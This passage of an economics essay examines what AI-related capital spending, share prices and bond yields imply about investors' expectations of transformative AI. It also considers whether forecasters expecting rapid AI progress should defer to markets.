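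Chen, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, had AI agents write nearly all of the paper from his outline, and wrote only the preface and most of one appendix himself. He says that one of the three main propositions, about whether households would want to block AI, is wrong as written. The share prices in the table don't depend on that proposition.

### Reading growth from spending

Companies' investments also reveal what they expect. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle spent about $380 billion on data centres, chips and other capital in 2025, up from $155 billion in 2022, and were expected to spend about $755 billion in 2026. In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter (2026) ask how productive AI would have to be to justify this spending. Jessica Wachter is a finance professor at the Wharton School, and Jonathan Wachter works at the investment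 firm Point72.

In this model, a company buys equipment until the last dollar spent only just pays for itself. AI equipment loses about a quarter of its value each year, and investors want a 15% return, so a dollar of equipment has to bring in 40 cents a year. If a breakthrough multiplies the AI business's productivity by B, companies will want B times as much equipment before the last dollar again brings in only 40 cents a year.

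B can then be worked out from the spending. At $155 billion a year, the companies were just replacing what wore out, so they must have owned about $620 billion of equipment. From 2024 to 2027 they are expected to spend $2,452 billion. This has to cover a year's wear on the old equipment, the purchase of the extra equipment, and three years' wear on the larger total:

2,452/620 = 0.25 + (B − 1) + 3 × 0.25 × B.

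This gives a B of about 2.7, so managers must believe that AI has made this part of the economy about 2.7 times as productive, or they are wasting their shareholders' money. Since it started at only about 3% of the American economy, the increase adds about 5% to GDP by 2030.

Wachter and Wachter then allow for further jumps of the same size, with a 50% chance of one in 2029 and a 50% chance of another in 2030.

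| Further jumps | Probability | Added to GDP by 2030 | AI's share of the economy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 5% | 8% |
| One | 50% | 20% | 19% |
| Two | 25% | 58% | 39% |

The average gain is about 26%, or 3.3% a year for seven years. Most economists would consider this enormous. In 2024, Daron Acemoglu estimated from the tasks AI can do that it would raise productivity by about 0.7% over ten years. But even two further jumps would add only about 8% a year, far below the 30% growth that defines transformative AI in the work on interest rates.

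Only the first row comes from the spending. The other two depend on the 50% probabilities, which Wachter and Wachter chose to represent the greatest possible uncertainty. If the chance of each further jump were 10%, the average gain would be about 8%.

The first row is also uncertain. None of the five companies has published a spending forecast for 2027, so that year's figure of $1,090 billion, which makes up 44% of the total, is the economists' own estimate. B falls to about 2 if we leave out 2027 and apply the same reasoning to 2024–2026. But some of the $155 billion spent in 2022 went on things like Amazon's warehouses, so the companies started with less AI equipment than that figure suggests, which would make B larger.

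A more serious doubt is that the method measures what managers believe, and they may be wrong, as telephone companies were in the late 1990s when they laid far more fibre-optic cable than anyone then needed. Each company may also be spending as if it will win the whole market. Wachter and Wachter accept both possibilities. They repeat the calculation for each company as if it expected to be the only survivor, and still get values of B from 2.0 for Amazon to 6.1 for Oracle. This shows that individual companies' spending also requires great optimism, but not that they can all earn it back.

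### Growth from the dividend yield

Wachter and Wachter use share prices to forecast the years after 2030. In May 2026 the dividend yield on the S&P 500 was 1.06%, and the 30-year real interest rate was 2.7%. They add a 5% risk premium to the interest rate to get a required return of nearly 8%. When dividends grow steadily, the dividend yield equals the required return minus the growth rate, so investors must expect real dividends to grow by about 7% a year forever. In their model, this corresponds to a 4% chance each year of another jump in AI productivity.

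Growth of 7% would be far above the 2 or 3% a year at which the American economy has usually grown. But the result depends heavily on the assumptions. American companies also return money to shareholders by buying back shares. If these purchases, after allowing for new shares, are worth another 1.5% of share prices each year, total payments only have to grow by about 5% a year. If investors also want a risk premium of 3% instead of 5%, the required growth drops to about 3%, which is roughly normal.

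| Assumed risk premium | Expected growth, counting dividends only | Expected growth, counting buybacks too |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6.6% | 5.1% |
| 3% | 4.6% | 3.1% |

Inferring a growth forecast from AI share prices runs into the joint-hypothesis problem again, because the forecast depends on the risk premium one assumes. People can reasonably disagree about that premium, and the same prices can imply either a decade of exceptional economic growth or an ordinary one, depending on whose estimate is used.

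The premium investors require for holding shares may depend on AI. In Wachter and Wachter's model, an AI boom makes everyone richer, so shares that do well in a boom pay out when people need the money least. If AI came to dominate the economy, investors with a γ of 3 would require a return about three percentage points higher to hold shares. In Chen's model, a boom makes the typical household poorer, so investors accept a lower return on AI shares. Whether AI raises or lowers the required return therefore depends on who gets the gains, which we can't tell from share prices.

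### A fall without a mistake

Pastor and Veronesi argue in *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices* (2009) that shares in a new technology can soar and then collapse even if investors never make a mistake.

Uncertainty about growth can make a share more valuable. Suppose investors require a 10% annual return. A company whose dividends will certainly grow by 4% a year is worth 1/0.06, or about 17 times its dividend. If its growth is equally likely to be 1% or 7%, it is worth 11 or 33 times its dividend, an average of 22. The average growth rate is still 4%, but 7% growth raises the value by more than 1% growth lowers it. A very high price for a young company with no record can therefore be reasonable. If growth in this example turns out to be 1%, the shares fall from 22 to 11 times the dividend and lose half their value.

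The shares may also fall if the technology succeeds. While few people depend on the technology, its failure would do little harm, and investors can protect themselves by owning many different shares. Once the whole economy depends on it, its failure would hurt everyone at once, so investors demand a higher return. In the example, suppose investors first learn that growth will be 7%, and the price rises from 22 to 33 times dividends. As the technology spreads, the required return rises from 10% to 12% and the price falls to 20 times dividends, so shareholders lose 40% from the peak even though the technology worked as well as anyone had hoped.

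Investors would have allowed for this only a little while widespread adoption seemed unlikely. In hindsight the prices look like a bubble because historians mostly study technologies that did take over, which are the ones whose required return rose. An investor at the time couldn't have known that the technology she was investing in would be one of them. Pastor and Veronesi found support for this explanation in the prices of American railway shares before the Civil War and of internet shares around 2000. As each technology spread, its shares moved more closely with the rest of the market.

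At today's dividend yield of 1.06%, the return investors require (r) is only about one percentage point higher than the growth they expect (g). If they required one point more and expected the same growth, prices would fall by nearly half. So a crash in AI shares would be weak evidence that AI had disappointed.

Their theory fits the present less well in one respect, because investors already can't avoid much of the risk by owning other shares. By late 2025 the five largest American companies, all involved in AI, made up nearly 30% of the S&P 500. Investors may therefore have raised their required return some time ago. If so, current prices reflect higher expected profits than the reverse valuation assumed.

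### Official warnings and an essay

On 8 October 2025, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that "the risk of a sharp market correction has increased". It said share prices looked stretched, especially for technology companies focused on AI. On the same day, Kristalina Georgieva, the head of the International Monetary Fund, said valuations were heading towards the levels of the internet boom 25 years earlier. Seven months later, the S&P 500 was trading at 94 times its dividends.

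Lucas's argument doesn't rule out warnings like these, because they give neither a date nor a probability. Even if the Bank of England had warned of a 20% chance of a 40% fall within a year, investors could have believed it and kept their shares, as long as they expected to gain about 10% if no crash came.

The lack of numbers also makes the warnings almost impossible to judge afterwards. Officials could use the historical record to be more specific, since about half of the American industries whose shares had doubled in two years, well ahead of the market, crashed within the next two years. But officials want banks to prepare for a crash, and a vague warning may be enough for that.

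In February 2026, the investment-research firm Citrini Research published *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, a near-future scenario in which AI works extremely well, companies replace their office workers, the workers stop spending, and share prices collapse. Citrini did not present it as a prediction, but commentators blamed it for a fall in share prices soon afterwards. The Mercatus Center, introducing its interview with Halperin, calls the essay "famous but flawed".

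An efficient market shouldn't react much to an essay that contains no new facts. It might react a little if investors hadn't already thought the possibility through, because the essay would save them time. Suppose the imagined crisis would cut share prices by 40%. If the essay raised investors' estimate of the probability of that crisis by 2.5 percentage points, the market should fall by 1%. If investors had read the essay as a reliable forecast, prices should have fallen by most of the 40% at once, as Lucas said, but nothing like that happened.

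But it is hard to show that the essay caused anything. If daily changes in the market have a standard deviation of 1%, the market will fall by at least 1% on about one day in six, and commentators will usually attribute the fall to some event. This was a single essay, and the studies of bond yields needed dozens of releases to separate an effect of this size from noise.

If investors did sell because of it, they sold because they now thought AI might be more powerful than they had supposed. Anyone using the stock market to measure confidence in AI would have seen prices fall that day and concluded that confidence had fallen too.

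## Should someone who expects transformative AI soon defer to the market?

When Chow and colleagues published their post in January 2023, the American 30-year real interest rate was about 1.4%. In their model, it would have been about three percentage points higher if investors had shared Cotra's probabilities. They thought that either the market was right and anyone who expected transformative AI soon should expect it much later, or the market was wrong and she could make a great deal of money. A three-point rise would cost holders of long-term Treasury bonds about $1 trillion. Chow and colleagues doubted that professional investors would overlook so much money, so they leaned towards deferring to the market.

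The $1 trillion is what bondholders would lose, and a trader gains only on the bonds she sold before their price fell. Her possible profit depends on the trade she chooses.

### Borrowing

The simplest trade is to borrow. Someone who sees a 50% chance of extinction next year and can borrow $10 without interest expects to repay $5 on average. She benefits even if other investors never agree with her.

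Borrowing to spend sooner has only a small benefit for someone who wants to spend the money on herself. Suppose she has 40 years of spending ahead of her, sees a 50% chance that everyone will die in ten years, and can borrow at a real rate of zero. With a γ of 1, she should spend 60% more than usual for ten years and then, if she is still alive, 20% less for the other thirty. On average, this is worth as much to her as spending 5.6% more in every year she lives. A positive real interest rate would reduce the gain. She would also need a house or salary to borrow against, since banks don't accept a forecast about AI as security.

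Borrowing makes more sense for someone with an urgent use for the money. Chow and colleagues suggest that philanthropists could borrow to pay for AI safety research now, though a foundation with an endowment can spend it faster instead. But people who expect AI to go well have a reason to save. In Maresca's earlier model, a household's wealth when the technology arrives determines its share of later AI income, so a household that had borrowed and spent would regret it.

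### Betting against bonds

A bond that makes a single inflation-adjusted payment of one dollar in 30 years costs 54.9 cents at a real yield of 2% and 40.7 cents at 3%. A one-point rise in the yield cuts the price by 26%, and a three-point rise cuts it by 59%. A trader who has sold such bonds short gains the amount by which the price falls. If the yield falls by a point instead, the price rises by 35% and she may have to find more cash at once.

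Waiting costs money too. She has to pay the bond's yield to whoever lent it to her, while the cash from the sale earns only a short-term rate. On 12 November 2026 the 30-year Treasury bond yielded 5.43% and overnight loans between banks paid 3.88%, according to the Federal Reserve's *Selected Interest Rates* (2026). Betting against ordinary 30-year bonds therefore costs about 1.5% a year, plus a fee for borrowing them. If the bet will eventually pay 59%, it breaks even when the chance of a payoff each year is about one in 40.

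An investor who is confident of transformative AI within ten years should expect much better odds than that, so the holding cost doesn't ruin the trade. The greater difficulty is that the trade helps her only if other investors change their minds while money is still useful to her. If they wait until growth has taken off, when a dollar is worth a fifth as much to her, the yearly chance of their changing their minds has to be about one in eight for the trade to be worthwhile. If AI kills everyone before bond prices move, she gets nothing. Chow and his co-authors acknowledge this risk, but they point out that it requires both a very sudden takeoff and investors who notice nothing beforehand.

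According to one reply to the post, the wait could prolong itself because, once the open-minded investors have sold their bonds, the next person to be convinced may expect years without a gain and so decide not to sell. If she did sell, she could be right about AI and still lose money. In Maresca's later model, according to the abstract on Marginal Revolution, transformative AI slightly lowers yields at every maturity, which would raise bond prices.

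### How the bond bet has done

The table shows how the bet has gone since the post appeared. The last column tracks the value of $100 invested in January 2023 in the 30-year bond described above, using the 30-year yield throughout. The figures up to May 2026 are monthly averages from the St. Louis Fed.

| Date | 30-year real yield | Value of the bond, after inflation |
|---|---|---|
| January 2023 | 1.42% | $100 |
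| October 2023 | 2.48% | $74 |
| September 2024 | 1.93% | $89 |
| May 2025 | 2.62% | $74 |
| May 2026 | 2.73% | $74 |
| 12 November 2026 | 3.24% | $66 |

A trader who sold $100 of these bonds in January 2023 had made about $34 by November 2026, before interest and fees. But her gain in May 2026 was no larger than in October 2023, and she had lost more than half of it in between. The starting date also mattered. The same bet made in January 2019 would have been down about $61 by November 2021, because the yield fell from 1.19% to −0.44%.

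AI doesn't seem to be the main reason that yields rose. Apart from the war in Iran and heavy borrowing, Econbrowser's *Major Shocks, Major Real Interest Rate Increases* (2026) points to a jump after President Trump's "Liberation Day" tariffs. *30-year US Treasury yield hits highest level in 19 years* (Towfighi, 2026) notes that long-term yields were also rising in Britain and Japan. Andrews and Farboodi found that yields have tended to fall around AI releases, so news about AI has, if anything, hurt the trade. The profit is therefore weak evidence that the trader was right about AI.

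The rise in yields is also awkward for people who deferred to the market in 2023. Chow and his co-authors had already attributed a two-point rise during 2022 to inflation, the war in Ukraine and central banks. That was sensible, but someone who counts low rates as evidence against transformative AI can't blame every rise on something else. The 30-year real yield has risen 1.6 points since the end of 2022, more than the 1.1 points that a 20% chance of transformative AI by 2043 would add in Chow and his co-authors' model. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* said that if transformative AI were on the way, we should expect high interest rates and high prices for AI assets. Both have since risen a good deal, so anyone who accepted that test in 2023 should now think transformative AI at least a little more likely.

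### A fund that bought AI shares

Leopold Aschenbrenner, the best-known investor to bet on rapid AI progress, bought shares. A former OpenAI researcher, he started the hedge fund Situational Awareness in 2024. It gained 47% in the first half of 2025, when the S&P 500 returned 6%, according to PYMNTS's *Ex-OpenAI Prodigy Turns $1.5B Hedge Fund Into AI Bet*. The German article *Von plus 439 auf minus 67 Prozent* (2026) puts its gain for all of 2025 at 193%. The fund then gained 439% in the first half of 2026 and lost 65% in the third quarter, according to International Business Times UK's *AI Hedge Fund Lost 65% in One Quarter* (2026).

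An investor who put in $100 at the start of 2025 would have had about $1,580 in June 2026 and $550 at the end of September. But someone who invested in June 2026 had lost about two-thirds of her money by then.

According to the German article, the fund had bought about four dollars of shares for each dollar of its own. At that ratio, a 17% fall in the shares would wipe out about two-thirds of the fund's capital. When AI shares fell in July, its banks demanded more collateral. On 30 July it sold most of its listed shares to a larger rival, Citadel, at a discount that *Situational Awareness, the hedge fund making headlines, explained* (Buchwald, 2026) calls steep. The shares it had sold rose by 20% or more that day. Shleifer and Vishny's specialists were likewise forced to sell when prices were most attractive to buyers. Without the borrowed money, the fund would have lost money in July but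 kept its shares.

Someone with an unusual view of AI beat the market over 21 months, even after a disaster. But this is only one fund, and it is known because its early results were so good. The Straits Times' *Who is Leopold Aschenbrenner and why is Wall Street watching?* (2026) describes the fund's portfolio as mostly chip and memory makers, cloud providers and power companies. Such companies would do well in an ordinary investment boom, so the fund's gains don't show that transformative AI is close.

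The fund also illustrates why bond prices may reflect little of what AI insiders believe. A three-point rise in yields would earn a bond trader 59%, but a stake in a successful laboratory can grow many times over. Halperin told the Mercatus Center podcast that people in San Francisco were putting tens of billions of dollars and their own careers into such organizations. Even if they did bet on bonds, their positions would be small relative to the Treasury market, which Richter (2026) puts at $31.8 trillion in *30-Year Treasury Yield still 5.06%, 30-Year TIPS Yield Highest since 2010 Reintroduction*. At its height, Situational Awareness controlled about $45 billion, including borrowed money, or 0.14% of that amount.

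### Wrong but not exploitable

Barberis and Thaler point out that prices can be wrong without offering an easy profit, so deferring to the market and getting rich are not the only options. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher known for his warnings about extinction, discussed such cases in his 2017 book *Inadequate Equilibria*, with housing as one example. It is very hard to sell a house short, so someone who knows that a city's houses are overpriced can refuse to buy one, but she can't push prices down or make money from their fall. He calls such a market inexploitable rather than efficient.

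Anyone with a brokerage account can bet against Treasury bonds, unlike houses. The bonds may still be inexploitable, because the bet could pay off too late to be useful. That would explain why someone who expects transformative AI soon doesn't sell short, but not why she would keep long-term bonds she already owns, since she could sell them today and spend or invest the money. If many large bondholders expected transformative AI soon, yields would rise without any short selling. The market can therefore be badly wrong only if most bondholders don't expect it.

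Traders may not have thought about transformative AI. According to a widely discussed reply to the post, prices only combine what traders have worked out, and traders haven't assigned any probability to transformative AI. Others answered that if traders ignore an important probability, someone else can still profit from it. They also pointed out that employees of Jane Street, a large trading firm, read the same forums, and that the firm had hosted a debate between Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson about how suddenly AI might take off. But another commenter noted that Jane Street doesn't make years-long bets on interest rates, so an employee who wanted to make one would have to leave and raise hundreds of millions of dollars.

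The commenters also argued about the start of the Covid pandemic, and some believed they had been ahead of investors. American shares began to crash on 20 February 2020. Two weeks earlier, one commenter's household had been discussing what to stock up on. Another replied that 21 February was the first day on which at least three countries outside China each reported ten or more new cases, so investors may have been waiting for proof that the virus was spreading. A third recalled a forecasting tournament in mid-January in which only one participant thought Covid was more likely than not to kill 10,000 people. At best, this shows that careful amateurs can be a few weeks ahead of the market. Investors also corrected themselves within weeks once the evidence came in, but evidence about explosive growth may not come until the growth has started.

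### How far to defer

Someone who expects transformative AI soon can defer to the market partially. How far she should move towards the market's view depends on how likely investors would have been to notice if transformative AI were coming. Suppose that real rates would certainly be low if it weren't coming within 30 years, and visibly high if it were and investors had noticed. The table shows what she should believe after seeing low rates.

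| Chance that investors would have noticed | If she started at 50% | If she started at 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 47% | 78% |
| 50% | 33% | 67% |
| 90% | 9% | 29% |

There are good reasons to put that chance fairly high. Thousands of professionals have money at stake, arguments about AI have been public for years, and lone forecasters who disagree with markets have a poor record. Chow and colleagues also cite the 1986 explosion of the space shuttle Challenger. Judging by share prices, investors seem to have identified the company responsible before any definitive information was public.

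But in that case traders had to choose among a few companies and could expect an answer fairly soon. Nobody has traded through a growth explosion, so investors have no past case to learn from, and a bond trader might wait decades to be proved right. The middle row seems a reasonable guess for a 30-year forecast. If it is right, low rates should make a believer noticeably less confident but shouldn't make her give up her view.

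Someone who expects transformative AI very soon should defer more to the market. In Chow and his co-authors' model, a 50% chance of it within ten years would add 6.5 percentage points to the 30-year rate, and even the 2026 rise in yields is far smaller than that. Far more traders also care about the next ten years than about the 2050s.

### What other forecasters expect

Forecasters on Metaculus seem to disagree sharply with the bond market. During 2025 their median date for the first general AI system was in the early 2030s. Chow and his co-authors say the argument from market efficiency doesn't apply to Metaculus, because forecasters there can't get rich by correcting the others. But a Metaculus forecast is about AI itself, so nobody has to guess how a change in the value of money has distorted it.

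The Metaculus forecast is also about what AI will be able to do, while real interest rates depend on growth and survival. Someone can expect rapid progress in AI without expecting very fast growth. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026) surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts and 38 unusually accurate forecasters between October 2025 and February 2026. The economists gave a 14% chance to a "rapid" scenario in which, by 2030, AI can run a company as well as a competent chief executive and robots can do nearly all industrial work. Even in that scenario, their median forecast for American growth in 2050 was 3.5% a year, compared with their overall forecast of 2.5%. They were 80% confident that growth in the rapid scenario would be between 1% and 7%.

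If bond investors agreed completely with these economists, the rapid scenario would raise the 30-year real rate by only about 0.14 percentage points, assuming a γ of 1, which is too little to detect. Real rates could therefore be low even if investors expect AI as capable as Metaculus describes within a decade, as long as they don't expect it to kill everyone or make the economy grow much faster.

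The economists gave several reasons for expecting so little extra growth. Companies took decades to make good use of electricity and computers, power plants and data centres are slow to build, the population is ageing, and no developed economy has sustained growth above 10%. Most of these explain why growth would start slowly, so they are less convincing for 2050, when robots would have been able to do nearly all industrial work, including building more robots, for twenty years. Someone who expects explosive growth can therefore accept that bond investors know as much about AI as she does and still think that they, like the economists, have underestimated its effect on growth.
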